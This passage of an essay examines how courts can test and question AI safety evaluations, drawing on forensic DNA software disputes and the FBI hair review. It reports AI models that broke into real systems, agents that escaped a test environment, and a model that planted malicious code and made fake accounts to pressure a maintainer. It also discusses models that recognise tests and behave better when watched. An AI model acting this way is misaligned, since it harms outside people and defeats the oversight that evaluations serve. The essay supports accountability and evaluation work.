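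Self-examination can still produce useful evidence, especially when the evidence is unfavourable to the examiner. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company found the four incidents in which its models broke into real systems. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three. The search missed the fourth, which was in a set of transcripts that staff came across in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found no other cases as serious.

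The fourth incident came to light because Anthropic was preparing to show its work to an outsider. A Claude model did the last round of reviewing Claude's behaviour, so an opponent could fairly ask how many known incidents that reviewer would catch if someone planted them. Hiring an outside firm doesn't guarantee a sound test either, since the same evaluation partner built all four of the tests that went wrong.

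Employees can come under pressure too. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. On 9 October the company said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its corporate interests. OpenAI said the three had violated policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

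Nobody outside the company can yet tell which account is right. METR had published a detailed report on the incident in late August, so OpenAI had not excluded METR. The researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, a lack of written objections in a company's files is weaker evidence that its staff had no doubts about a test.

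None of this is evidence about the invented developer's 300 conversations, but it does suggest questions for the staff who ran them. The man's lawyer should question them under oath about whether anyone proposed testing longer conversations, who turned it down, and whether their pay or promotion depended on the release date.

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness makes testing an AI model more like testing a human examiner than analysing a blood sample. If the model recognises the test, the test is no longer blind, even if the people running it are independent.

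The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, faced this problem when it investigated an incident in its own testing. In July 2026 it was testing Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills and had given the model internet access. The model tried to slip malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. In nine of the 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

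*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's replay of the incident in a simulation. The institute added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The more it added, the more often Mythos 5 said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but the model kept attacking in every sample. When the institute also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

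The same gap could matter in a medical case. A developer might show that its chatbot calls a combination of medicines dangerous when asked directly. That wouldn't establish that the chatbot avoids recommending the combination during a long conversation about something else.

The institute then put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs. Among newer Anthropic models, the rate was 1 percent for Opus 5, 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. But the newer models were much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their conduct, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not be confident that better training explained the improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and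 the institute disagree about the explanation.

Such a test can exaggerate the danger if the model thinks its targets are fake, because it may then behave worse than it would with real people. It can also understate the danger, since a model that thinks someone is checking its conduct may behave better than usual. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, stated in 89 percent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32 percent attack rate is hard to interpret.

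The institute advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thought it was in a simulation. That seems right, especially since Mythos 5 had wrongly described real people as simulated. A clean result deserves less trust if the model recognised the test, and in a lawsuit the developer is usually the side relying on that result.

It is hard to tell whether a model noticed that it was being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test of its conduct in only 2 percent of its written reasoning, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45 percent of the time. The true figure could lie anywhere between the two, because the question may have prompted some of those answers, and a search of the reasoning for words like "test" would have missed any suspicion the model didn't write down.

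*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple statistical tool could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of six models. Given one prompt of each kind, the tool would correctly pick out the test prompt more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This result does not show that the models act on the difference.

The evidence is mixed on whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned being tested refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. It also cites experiments in which altering the internal signals linked to awareness changed how often a model complied with harmful requests. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition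 Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the testers measured. An expert who tells a court that a model "was not evaluation-aware" should therefore have to explain how the testers checked.

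The model's awareness of being tested is probably a smaller problem in the developer's 300 conversations than it was in the hacking tests. A short question about a medicine looks like thousands the chatbot receives every day. But staff tend to write complete, correctly spelled questions, while a worried patient may leave out the dose and misspell the drug. The developer could mix its 300 questions with 300 from real users and ask the same model to tell them apart. If the model did no better than chance, the clean result would be unlikely to come from the model recognizing the test.

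Suppose instead that the chatbot recognised 135 of the 300 as tests and took special care with those. Only the other 165 would be evidence about ordinary use, and the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate would rise from about 1 percent to about 1.8 percent. That change is modest, so the man's lawyer would do better to spend her time on the length of the conversations and the accuracy of the scorer.

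The model's awareness of being tested would matter more in a new test of long conversations, because it is harder to script a patient who stays convincing for a hundred messages. The testers could take stored conversations with real users, remove the names, and have the model write the next reply at a point where the user asked about medication. The text before that reply would all come from an ordinary conversation, so it would give the model little sign of a test.

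## Getting the access needed to repeat the test

The developer controls nearly everything an outside expert would need to run a new test of long conversations, including the stored chats, the hidden instructions and the model itself. Defence lawyers in criminal cases have spent years asking crime laboratories and software companies for similar material, and judges have often refused to order its disclosure.

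### What a second expert needs

An expert who wants to repeat a forensic test needs some of the original sample, the first laboratory's raw data, a full account of its method, and money.

The sample needed to repeat a test may not survive. After a stranger molested a boy in Arizona in 1983, police failed to refrigerate the boy's clothing, and the semen on it deteriorated. A jury convicted Larry Youngblood of the crime. In 1988 the US Supreme Court let the conviction stand, holding that losing evidence that might have helped a defendant violates the Constitution only if the police acted in bad faith. A more sensitive DNA test on what remained cleared Youngblood in 2000.

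Raw data can partly replace the sample. The 17 analysts who reviewed the mixture from the Georgia gang-rape case worked only from the original charts, and most disagreed with the first laboratory. But charts would not have helped Adam Scott, because his DNA was already in the sample when the machine produced them.

The Supreme Court held in *Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985) that states must provide a psychiatrist when a poor defendant's sanity is seriously in question. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022) points out that it is still unclear whether poor defendants have a right to other experts. The people who know a forensic program best also tend to work for the company that sells it to the police. As a civil plaintiff, the injured man has no right to a free expert. His lawyers would normally pay for one and recover the cost if they win. The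 judge can also appoint a neutral expert under Rule 706 and divide the fee between the parties.

### What outsiders found in New York's software

New York City's medical examiner developed a probabilistic genotyping program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and used it in about 1,350 criminal investigations between 2011 and 2017. For years the office refused to let defence experts examine the code or run the program, even if they promised secrecy. ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code* reports that a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ruled in July 2016 that the code was relevant. She gave the defence access under a protective order, which restricts who may see material and what they may do with it. ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* reports that she lifted the order a year later at the request of a news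 organisation, which published the code.

Nathaniel Adams, a defence expert, found a function that the laboratory had never mentioned in its testimony or published papers. The function added up the frequencies of the observed alleles at each location in the DNA. If the total reached 97 percent in any of four population groups, the program dropped that location from the calculation without telling the user. This can hurt an innocent suspect, because when a mixture contains all the common alleles but lacks a rare one that the suspect carries, the missing allele is evidence in his favour, and FST discarded it. The office had added the function in 2011, after a state commission approved the program, and did not report the change.

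In *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues measured the effect by running the published program with the function on and off. The function affected 104 of the 439 mixtures in the laboratory's own validation study. They then compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed to them, for a total of 28,000 comparisons. By their count, the function turned five correct results into false inclusions and four false inclusions into correct results, but their detailed figures show 23 false inclusions both with and without it. The number of false inclusions above the weakest category of support, however, rose from five to nine.

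That is a modest effect, and the researchers found no sign that the office meant to disadvantage defendants. But nobody outside the office could have known that the effect was modest, or that the function existed, until a judge ordered access.

### *Pickett* and the trade-secret argument

In April 2017 two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police arrested Corey Pickett nearby and found a revolver along the route he had taken. The DNA on the revolver was too poor for traditional analysis, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose TrueAllele program linked Pickett to it. His lawyers asked for the program's source code.

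Mark Perlin, the company's co-founder, objected that at least ten other groups had developed similar software and that a competitor could profit from the code. The company had already published its method and let people test the program online. Perlin also thought reading the code would be impractical, because a person reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to get through the 170,000 lines.

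The company did offer to let Pickett's expert inspect the code, but only under video surveillance and with handwritten notes, and the expert would automatically owe $1 million for any breach of the terms. The company and the prosecutors later dropped some conditions but kept the automatic liability and the handwritten notes. The trial judge denied Pickett's request.

In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed that decision. The judges reasoned that trade-secret law protects a company from its competitors and was not meant to hide relevant information from an accused person. A protective order could serve both interests. Pickett's lawyers had proposed one that barred anyone with a stake in competing software, kept the filings under seal and exposed violators to civil and criminal penalties. Courts already use protective orders for valuable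 code in patent cases. A model order from the federal court in Northern California lets experts print parts of the code for analysis and includes no automatic fine.

The ruling covers test records, bug reports and change logs as well as the code. A defendant must first show a particular need, and the judge should consider:

1. whether there is a rational basis for the request, including support from an expert
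2. how specific the request is
3. how the court can protect the company's property
4. anything else that is unusual about the case.

Pickett met the test. Perlin had written six of the seven peer-reviewed validation studies of TrueAllele and advised on the other, and none of the studies had examined whether the code did what the company claimed. Eighteen other courts had refused similar requests, but the New Jersey judges called this precedent a "house of cards" because many of those courts had relied on one 2012 Pennsylvania ruling that accepted Perlin's view of the matter.

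### Who found the errors in STRmix

The same judges supported their ruling by citing errors in STRmix, but *Pickett* is an unreliable source for that history. The judges wrote that the program produced false results in sixty cases, and that analysts discovered the errors after STRmix had to reveal its code. Later in the opinion, they conceded that testing had found the errors before anyone spotted them in the code.

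STRmix (2021), the developers' reply, lists 14 coding errors in released versions. Users or company staff noticed three because results looked odd, and found the other 11 by calculating intermediate results separately. Outsiders had inspected the code three times without finding any error that affected the results, although some such errors were present at the time. The figure of sixty cases came from an Australian newspaper report about Queensland. The developers say the laboratory reissued 24 statements before the cases reached court, with minor changes to some likelihood ratios.

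The developers have an interest in this account, but it is consistent with the judges' concession and with STRmix (2016), a statement the company published five years before *Pickett*. The statement describes one error that another laboratory found by repeating calculations by hand, and a second that came to light after Queensland's health department reported a problem in December 2014.

### Access to the program without its code

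Other judges have since decided that a defendant who can run the software doesn't need to read its code. In *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, a case about a gun found in a bag, TrueAllele had produced a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion against the defendant. His lawyers had the algorithm, a computer running the program, about 27,000 DNA profiles from a university laboratory, and a log of changes to the code. Bove (2026), writing for a federal appeals court, found this sufficient and refused to treat the Daubert hearing as a way to obtain documents. In *The People v. John Wakefield*, DiFiore (2022) had likewise found no error in a New York judge's refusal to order disclosure of TrueAllele's code. In *State of New Jersey v. Paul J Caneiro* (New Jersey Superior Court, 2025), a trial judge held a hearing on STRmix and then refused to exclude its results.

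The access that Anderson's lawyers had would help the injured man's expert more than source code would. Most of a chatbot's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that developers set by training, and nobody can find a medical error by reading them. But the product also includes ordinary code and text, such as filters and hidden instructions, which a developer can change without telling anyone, as New York's laboratory did with FST. The man's lawyer should therefore ask for a working copy of the whole product and a log of every change to it.

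### Testing on cases like the one in dispute

Abebe and colleagues address what a defence expert should do after getting access. Like the defence in *Gissantaner*, they worry about averages. A DNA program that is always right for 99 percent of mixtures and always wrong for the other 1 percent is useless to a defendant whose sample is in that 1 percent.

In their notation, *A* is the program, *Q* is a group of test cases, and *F* is the set of groups that the defence has chosen. A check gives *A* a pass or a fail on each group. The program passes overall only if:

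check(*A*, *Q*) = pass, for every *Q* in *F*

Its worst group therefore decides the result. The defence carries out three steps:

1. It gathers test cases with known answers. For DNA these come from existing studies, including a public collection with several hundred mixtures. If hardly any resemble the sample in dispute, that is already a reason to doubt the program.
2. It chooses features of the case and forms a group from each feature or combination of features. If the disputed sample holds about 100 picograms of DNA, one group might contain every test mixture with 95 to 105 picograms. Another might match the number of contributors, and another might match both.
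3. It chooses a measure of performance and a pass mark, such as a maximum rate of wrongly including someone. If a group is too small to give a confident answer, the program fails the check.

A defence lawyer could choose groups so narrow that no program would pass. Abebe and colleagues acknowledge this danger and expect the ordinary rule against irrelevant evidence to limit it, but they do not settle what happens when prosecutors dispute the choices.

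The method also works for a language model. The injured man's expert might choose four features of his chat: it had more than fifty messages, it concerned two medicines that interact, he had said he was relying on earlier advice, and the product's memory was on. Those features give four groups defined by a single feature and six defined by a pair. Testers can write new conversations to fill each group, so a shortage of data doesn't justify skipping the test, but doctors have to supply the right answers.

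A pass mark that allows no failures can be unfair to the developer. If the expert runs 59 independent conversations in each of the ten groups, 59 clean results in a group put the upper limit on its failure rate at 5 percent. But a model that fails only one time in 200 in every group would still miss that pass mark in at least one group about 95 percent of the time. With 300 conversations per group, the expert could allow up to eight failures and still keep the upper limit below 5 percent, but doctors would have to mark about five times as many replies.

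Later research suggests that access and money remain the main problems. For a 2024 paper, Angela Jin, one of Abebe's co-authors, and Niloufar Salehi interviewed 17 people who work in public defence. The interviewees described limited access to the software, too few experts, and judges and jurors who seldom questioned the software's output. Abebe and colleagues had proposed ready-made affidavits, shared testing tools, and public money for technical staff in defenders' offices. The lawyers in the coordinated California suits against OpenAI could similarly split the cost of one set of tests.

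### Why AI tests are harder to repeat

The version the developer tested may no longer be running, even if the product name is the same. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou put the same questions to GPT-4 in March and June 2023. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84 percent to 51 percent. Anyone who repeated the March test in June might have concluded that the first testers made a mistake.

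A chatbot's replies also vary because it usually chooses each word partly by chance. Turning that randomness off does not always make the replies identical. In 2025 researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times with the randomness off and got 80 different replies. The server was processing requests in batches of varying size, which slightly changed the arithmetic. After the researchers rewrote the software responsible, all 1,000 replies were identical.

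An expert who repeats a test should therefore compare failure rates rather than expect identical replies. Suppose the developer found no unsafe replies in 300 conversations and the man's expert finds three when repeating them. If the true rate was the same in both tests, each failure was equally likely to turn up in either one, so all three would fall in the second test about one time in eight. Three failures therefore don't show that the developer's result was wrong. If the expert found six, the chance of all of them falling in the second test would be only about one in 64 on the same assumption, which would be hard for the developer to dismiss.

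Developers of the leading commercial models rarely release the weights, so outsiders can usually only send prompts and read replies. Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued in 2024 that this access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Someone with the weights can examine the model's internal activity or retrain it briefly to bring out behaviour that ordinary prompts miss. The injured man's claim concerns the product's replies to an ordinary user, so his expert can probably do without the weights. A plaintiff who alleges that a model hid a dangerous ability would have a stronger reason to ask for them.

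Many companies' terms of use forbid attempts to get around safeguards, and testers who break these terms may lose their accounts. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to punish good-faith safety research. In a lawsuit, Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets one side ask to "inspect, copy, test, or sample" the other's electronic information, and California has a similar rule. Criminal defendants like Anderson have much narrower rights. Rule 34 also gives no access to independent researchers, though a plaintiff may need their published studies too.

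Real conversations contain other people's private information, and removing names may not hide the identity of someone who has described a rare illness and a home town. Even so, in a copyright suit by the *New York Times* and other publishers, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The injured man needs far fewer conversations, and the doctors could review them on a secure computer.

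### What a stored model makes possible

If the developer kept the version of the model the man used, his expert can load the chat up to the message just before the harmful advice, with the same hidden instructions and memory, and have the model write the next reply 1,000 times. No crime laboratory could run an experiment like this. If two of the replies are harmful, the man was very unlucky, but if 600 are, almost any test that included a conversation like his would have found the problem.

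The developer would fairly object that the replay tests a case already known to have gone wrong. Abebe and colleagues rule out such tests as trivial for judging how well a program works in general. The replay can still show whether the man's reply was a fluke, though not how often other users get bad advice.

The expert can also change one thing at a time, for example by deleting the first fifty messages and asking the same question again to see whether the length of the chat mattered. A DNA analyst can't remove one contributor from a bloodstain and repeat the test.

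### When the company holds the records

A company can be wrong about which records it has. In 2019 a Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on ran through a junction in Florida and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. In the resulting suit, *Benavides v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs asked for the car's data from around the time of the crash, and Tesla said it could not find it. The *Washington Post* reported in August 2025 that the plaintiffs had recovered the data from the car's computer with a hacker's help. The recovered files showed that the car had sent the data to Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash. A Tesla lawyer told the newspaper that the company had not thought it had the data.

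That month a jury found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million. The jurors heard much other evidence about Autopilot, so we can't tell from the verdict how much the recovered data mattered.

The plaintiffs could check Tesla's answer because they had the car's computer. A chatbot runs on the developer's servers, and the user has only a phone or laptop. The injured man should download his account data and keep his devices unchanged. The download may name the model that wrote each reply. If it does, the company probably has a record of which version was running, and his lawyer can ask for that record specifically.

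A developer can also give an outsider access voluntarily. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, and commented on what the company had left out of the public version. Another Anthropic report depended heavily on private evidence such as internal tests and a staff survey. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tried to mark each conclusion in that report that relied on evidence the public could not see. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

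In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Using internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

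METR's estimate deserves more weight than the same figure from Anthropic alone, because METR saw the data and had no model to sell. But readers of the public version have to trust METR's judgement, and the NIST reviewers of DNA mixture methods turned down a similar arrangement for that reason. A court should also reject this arrangement if the estimate is in dispute. In federal civil cases, an expert witness hired for the lawsuit must normally disclose the facts and data behind an opinion. Anthropic's concern about competitors may justify redactions in a public report, but it does not justify withholding the evidence from an opposing expert bound by a protective order.

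### A retest protocol for the worked case

The injured man's lawyer and the developer could agree on the following steps, or the judge could order them:

1. **Freeze the versions.** The developer stores the model it tested and the one the man used, each with its hidden instructions, filters and memory settings. It gives the court a hash of each stored copy. If the man's version is gone, the experts test the versions released just before and just after it.
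2. **Give both experts the same access.** They work on a separate server under a protective order, and the developer may not watch the other side's trial runs.
3. **Exchange prompts.** Both sides hand over their questions on the same day and explain how each group relates to the man's chat. The judge settles any objections before anyone sees a result. Because the models are frozen, the developer cannot train them on the questions.
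4. **Agree on the scoring.** The two sides jointly choose two doctors, who mark the replies without knowing which side's test produced them. The agreement defines an unsafe reply, sets the number of conversations and the pass mark, and covers refusals and crashed runs.
5. **Let each side run its own tests.** Each expert then repeats the other's.
6. **Report every run.** The server keeps its own count, so neither side can leave out a run unnoticed.

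The main test would ask both versions the same 300 questions at the start of a conversation and again after fifty messages. If the man's version gives unsafe advice one time in 50 after a long conversation, 300 independent questions would almost certainly reveal it. If it does so one time in 200, the test would miss the problem about 22 percent of the time. Two doctors would each need 100 hours to mark all 1,200 replies at five minutes per reply, which would probably be the largest cost of the test.

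The last step needs a signed agreement or a court order. US federal rules usually protect the work of an expert from disclosure if a party consults the expert but doesn't call them as a witness. Without an agreement or order, either side could run ten tests through consultants and show the jury only the most favorable result.

If the developer refuses to let anyone rerun its test, the man's lawyer can ask the judge to exclude the report and point to the question about independent access in the redraft of Rule 707.

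## Wording the conclusion so that it does not exceed the data

Even a well-run retest can mislead a jury if the expert overstates the result. FBI hair examiners overstated their results for decades, and the Bureau later reviewed the transcripts to count how often.

### The FBI hair review

A hair examiner compares a hair from the crime scene with one from the suspect under a microscope, looking at features such as pigment and inner structure. At most, this can show that the suspect belongs to a group of people with similar hair, and nobody knows how large the group is. In a 2002 study, FBI scientists ran DNA tests on 80 hairs that examiners had associated with a particular person and found that nine came from someone else.

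The FBI and the Justice Department agreed to review old cases after courts cleared three men whom three different FBI examiners had helped to convict. Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015) explains how the review worked. The government identified nearly 3,000 cases from before 2000, when DNA testing of hair became routine at the Bureau. Reviewers then read the transcripts of trials in which an examiner had used hair to link the defendant to the crime. If the defendant had pleaded guilty, they had only the laboratory report. They counted three kinds of statement as errors:

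1. The examiner said or implied that the hair came from the defendant and nobody else.
2. The examiner gave a probability that no data supported.
3. The examiner cited long experience as proof of accuracy.

By March 2015 the reviewers had found errors in 257 of 268 trials, or 96 percent. Of the 28 examiners, 26 had made erroneous statements in testimony or reports. *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent* (Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues, 2023) reports that a 2018 update found errors in 93 percent of 484 cases. The Los Angeles Times (2015) reported that hair examiners had no written standards for explaining results in court until 2012, which partly explains the errors.

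The 96 percent figure measures overstated testimony, and an overstated conclusion can still be true. In 1992, Virginia executed Roger Coleman for murder. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, the prosecutor told the jury it was "extremely unlikely that anyone else" would have hair consistent with the hair in evidence. Nobody had the data to support that claim, but in 2006 a DNA test matched Coleman to semen from the victim's body, with a profile that about one man in 19 million has.

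In the first 268 trials, 35 defendants were sentenced to death, and erroneous testimony had been given at the trials of 33 of them. By 2015, nine of the 35 had been executed and five had died of other causes. The Justice Department promised free DNA testing in some circumstances and said it would not raise time limits against federal prisoners who asked for a new trial. But most of the testimony had been given in state courts, which did not have to do the same. In Massachusetts, a judge overturned George Perrot's rape conviction in 2016, after 30 years, because an FBI examiner had overstated the significance of a single hair. Prosecutors dropped the case the next year.

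The review also left out state and local examiners, although the FBI had trained several hundred of them in two-week courses that used some of the same flawed language. Cole and colleagues included cases from any laboratory and found at least 129 people whose wrongful convictions rested partly on hair comparison. They also found that testimony the FBI would have called appropriate was just as damaging as erroneous testimony.

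### The prosecutor's fallacy

Lawyers can overstate a result too. Santae Tribble, one of the three men whose cases prompted the review, went to prison for killing a taxi driver in Washington, D.C. An FBI examiner had testified that a hair matched his in all microscopic characteristics. In closing argument, the prosecutor told the jury there was perhaps one chance in 10 million that the hair was someone else's. DNA tests later showed that none of the hairs in the case was Tribble's and that one came from a dog.

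The 10 million figure had no basis, but even a sound statistic misleads when someone misinterprets it. Suppose one person in a million has a certain DNA profile, and police find a man who has it. The chance that a random innocent person would match is one in a million. The prosecutor's fallacy is to conclude that the chance that this man is innocent is also one in a million. In a population of 60 million, about 60 people have the profile, so if no other evidence pointed to him, the chance that he left the DNA would be about one in 60.

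Defence lawyers can make the opposite mistake by calling the match worthless because 60 people fit, even though it has ruled out nearly everyone else. If other evidence had already narrowed the field to 1,000 men, the odds that the matching man was the source would be about 1,000 to one.

In Georgia, Gary Nelson spent 11 years on death row after he was convicted of killing a six-year-old girl. The head of a state laboratory claimed to have narrowed the source of a hair on her body to about 120 of the county's 60,000 Black residents, including Nelson. Even if that were true, the hair could have come from about 119 other people, but the district attorney told the jury that the laboratory head thought it had the same origin as Nelson's. The laboratory head had never examined the hair. The FBI had examined it and found it unsuitable for comparison, but prosecutors withheld the FBI's report.

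At Andrew Deen's rape trial in England in 1990, an expert put the chance of a random DNA match at one in 3 million, then wrongly agreed with the prosecuting barrister that this was the likelihood of the source being anyone but Deen. Several other men in Britain would have had the same profile. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 1993. Three years later, in *Doheny and Adams*, it told experts to say how rare the profile is and, if they have the data, how many people in the country would share it. The jury would then decide whether the source was the defendant or someone else with the same profile.

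Sally Clark, a solicitor, was tried for murder after her two baby sons died. A paediatrician told the jury that the chance of two natural cot deaths in a family like hers was one in 73 million. He got the figure by multiplying one in 8,543 by itself, ignoring anything in a family's genes or home that could affect both children. Even a correct figure would have needed to be compared with the chance of a mother murdering two babies, which is also extremely small. The appeal court freed her in 2003, mainly because a pathologist had not disclosed test results that pointed to an infection.

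The same reversal is easy to make with the developer's 300 clean conversations. A model that fails one time in a hundred has about a 5 percent chance of passing such a test, but that doesn't mean a model that passed has only a 5 percent chance of being that bad. Suppose 90 out of 100 models fail one time in a hundred and the other ten almost never fail. About four of the 90 would pass by luck, along with the ten good ones, so roughly 30 percent of the models that passed would be ones that fail one time in a hundred.

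### Rules on what experts may say

American experts used to tell juries that they held their opinions to a "reasonable degree of scientific certainty". The phrase came from the courts, and scientists do not use it in their own work. The National Commission on Forensic Science, which advised the Justice Department, objected that no scientific field had defined the threshold, so its meaning depended on the witness. In September 2016 the Attorney General told the department's laboratories to stop using the phrase. According to the National Institute of Justice, prosecutors were also to avoid it unless a judge or the law required it.

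The department also wrote rules on what examiners in each forensic discipline may say. The current firearms rules, reproduced in the Virginia Department of Forensic Science's *Reasonable Degree of Scientific Certainty Documents*, took effect in August 2023. Examiners may not claim to have excluded every other gun in the world, claim a zero error rate, or cite the number of examinations they have done as a measure of accuracy. They may still say that two marks came from the same source, which is what a jury will remember. Cole (2018), in *Forensics, Justice, and the Case for Science-Based Decision Making*, accused the department of ignoring scientific best practice when it released eight such sets of rules.

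One of the department's reasons for these rules was mistaken. A draft for blood and semen testing barred examiners from implying a zero error rate, but added that the procedures have no calculable error rate because human error is unpredictable (Department of Justice). Houston's blind tests measure human error by counting mistakes, which does not require predicting them.

Forensic bodies have tried to replace vague adjectives for likelihood ratios with fixed scales. The American column shows the Justice Department's wording for DNA software, and the British column shows a scale that forensic providers published in 2009.

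| Likelihood ratio | US wording | British wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 9 | Limited support | Weak or limited support |
| 10 to 99 | Limited support | Moderate support |
| 100 to 999 | Moderate support | Moderately strong support |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | Moderate support | Strong support |
| 10,000 to 999,999 | Strong support | Very strong support |
| 1 million or more | Very strong support | Extremely strong support |

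A fixed scale stops an expert from choosing a stronger adjective for the side that is paying, but the jury also needs the number, because a ratio of 5,000 is "moderate" in Washington and "strong" in London.

### What jurors hear

Experiments on mock jurors suggest that careful wording helps less than the people who write it hope. Forensic dentists' guidelines once defined a "match" as a general similarity found in a large share of the population. But in a 2008 study by Dawn McQuiston-Surrett and Michael Saks, lay people rated "match" as the strongest of the dentists' terms.

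In 2020 Brandon Garrett, Nicholas Scurich and William Crozier gave more than 1,000 people a summary of a criminal case, varying only the firearms examiner's wording. Guilty verdicts were about as common when the examiner said a match was "more likely than not" as when the examiner declared one outright. They fell only when the examiner said that the gun could not be excluded. In 2013 Garrett and Gregory Mitchell had found that people gave fingerprint evidence little more weight when a match was stated in bolder terms than when it was stated plainly, but gave it less weight when the examiner admitted the possibility of error.

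People can also misread conclusions stated as numbers. In 1987, William Thompson and Edward Schumann tested students for the prosecutor's fallacy, using a hair that would match 2 percent of people. About a fifth committed the fallacy when they read that there was only a 2 percent chance of a match if the suspect were innocent. Hardly any did when they read how many people in the city would also match, but more of that group dismissed the evidence altogether.

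Kristy Martire and colleagues found in 2013 that mock jurors changed their minds much less than a likelihood ratio warranted, whether it was given in words or numbers. When an expert said the evidence weakly supported guilt, participants tended to treat it as a reason to doubt guilt, especially if the expert used only words. The participants read short summaries alone, whereas real jurors hear cross-examination and deliberate together. Still, an expert presenting an AI test would do well to give a count, such as "up to 10 in every 1,000 conversations", and state the possibility of error in the same sentence.

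### "No evidence of" and "cannot"

A developer can truthfully write "we found no evidence of unsafe advice" after 300 clean conversations, after ten, or without running any. Ten clean conversations are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26 percent. A clean result is evidence against a problem only to the extent that the test would have found one, so the report should state the failure rate the test could be expected to detect.

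Reports on dangerous abilities can overstate their findings in a similar way when they say a model "cannot" do something. A model may fail a hacking task because it lacks the ability, because the testers made too few attempts, or because they did not draw the ability out with the right tools, instructions or extra training, which AI researchers call elicitation. Ten failures support the statement "it did not succeed in ten attempts with these tools", which an opponent can check, but they do not establish that the model cannot do the task.

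Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is more careful. It says that the company's models are "unlikely" to have strong hidden capabilities and lists as a limitation that they might be stronger than the company believes. It calls other claims "somewhat unlikely" or "very unlikely". A lawyer should ask what range of probabilities each of these phrases covers, because jurors who aren't told will assume a range of their own.

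### Two Anthropic reports that METR checked

Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026, argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, who were asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The report stated that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

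METR compared that sentence with the answers. The model's system card disclosed that five employees had at first chosen something other than "unlikely". Anthropic then contacted them to clarify. METR's more accurate version was that one participant, one of those five, gave no direct answer and the other fifteen, after the follow-up, put the chance below 50 percent. The survey offered no lower option, so the headline would have been the same if all fifteen had thought the chance was 40 percent.

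METR agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests and months of public use, but found that the evidence in the report was not enough to show this. A court could likewise accept that an AI safety claim is probably true and still refuse to let an expert say that the test proved it.

The August report told the public that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just under two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

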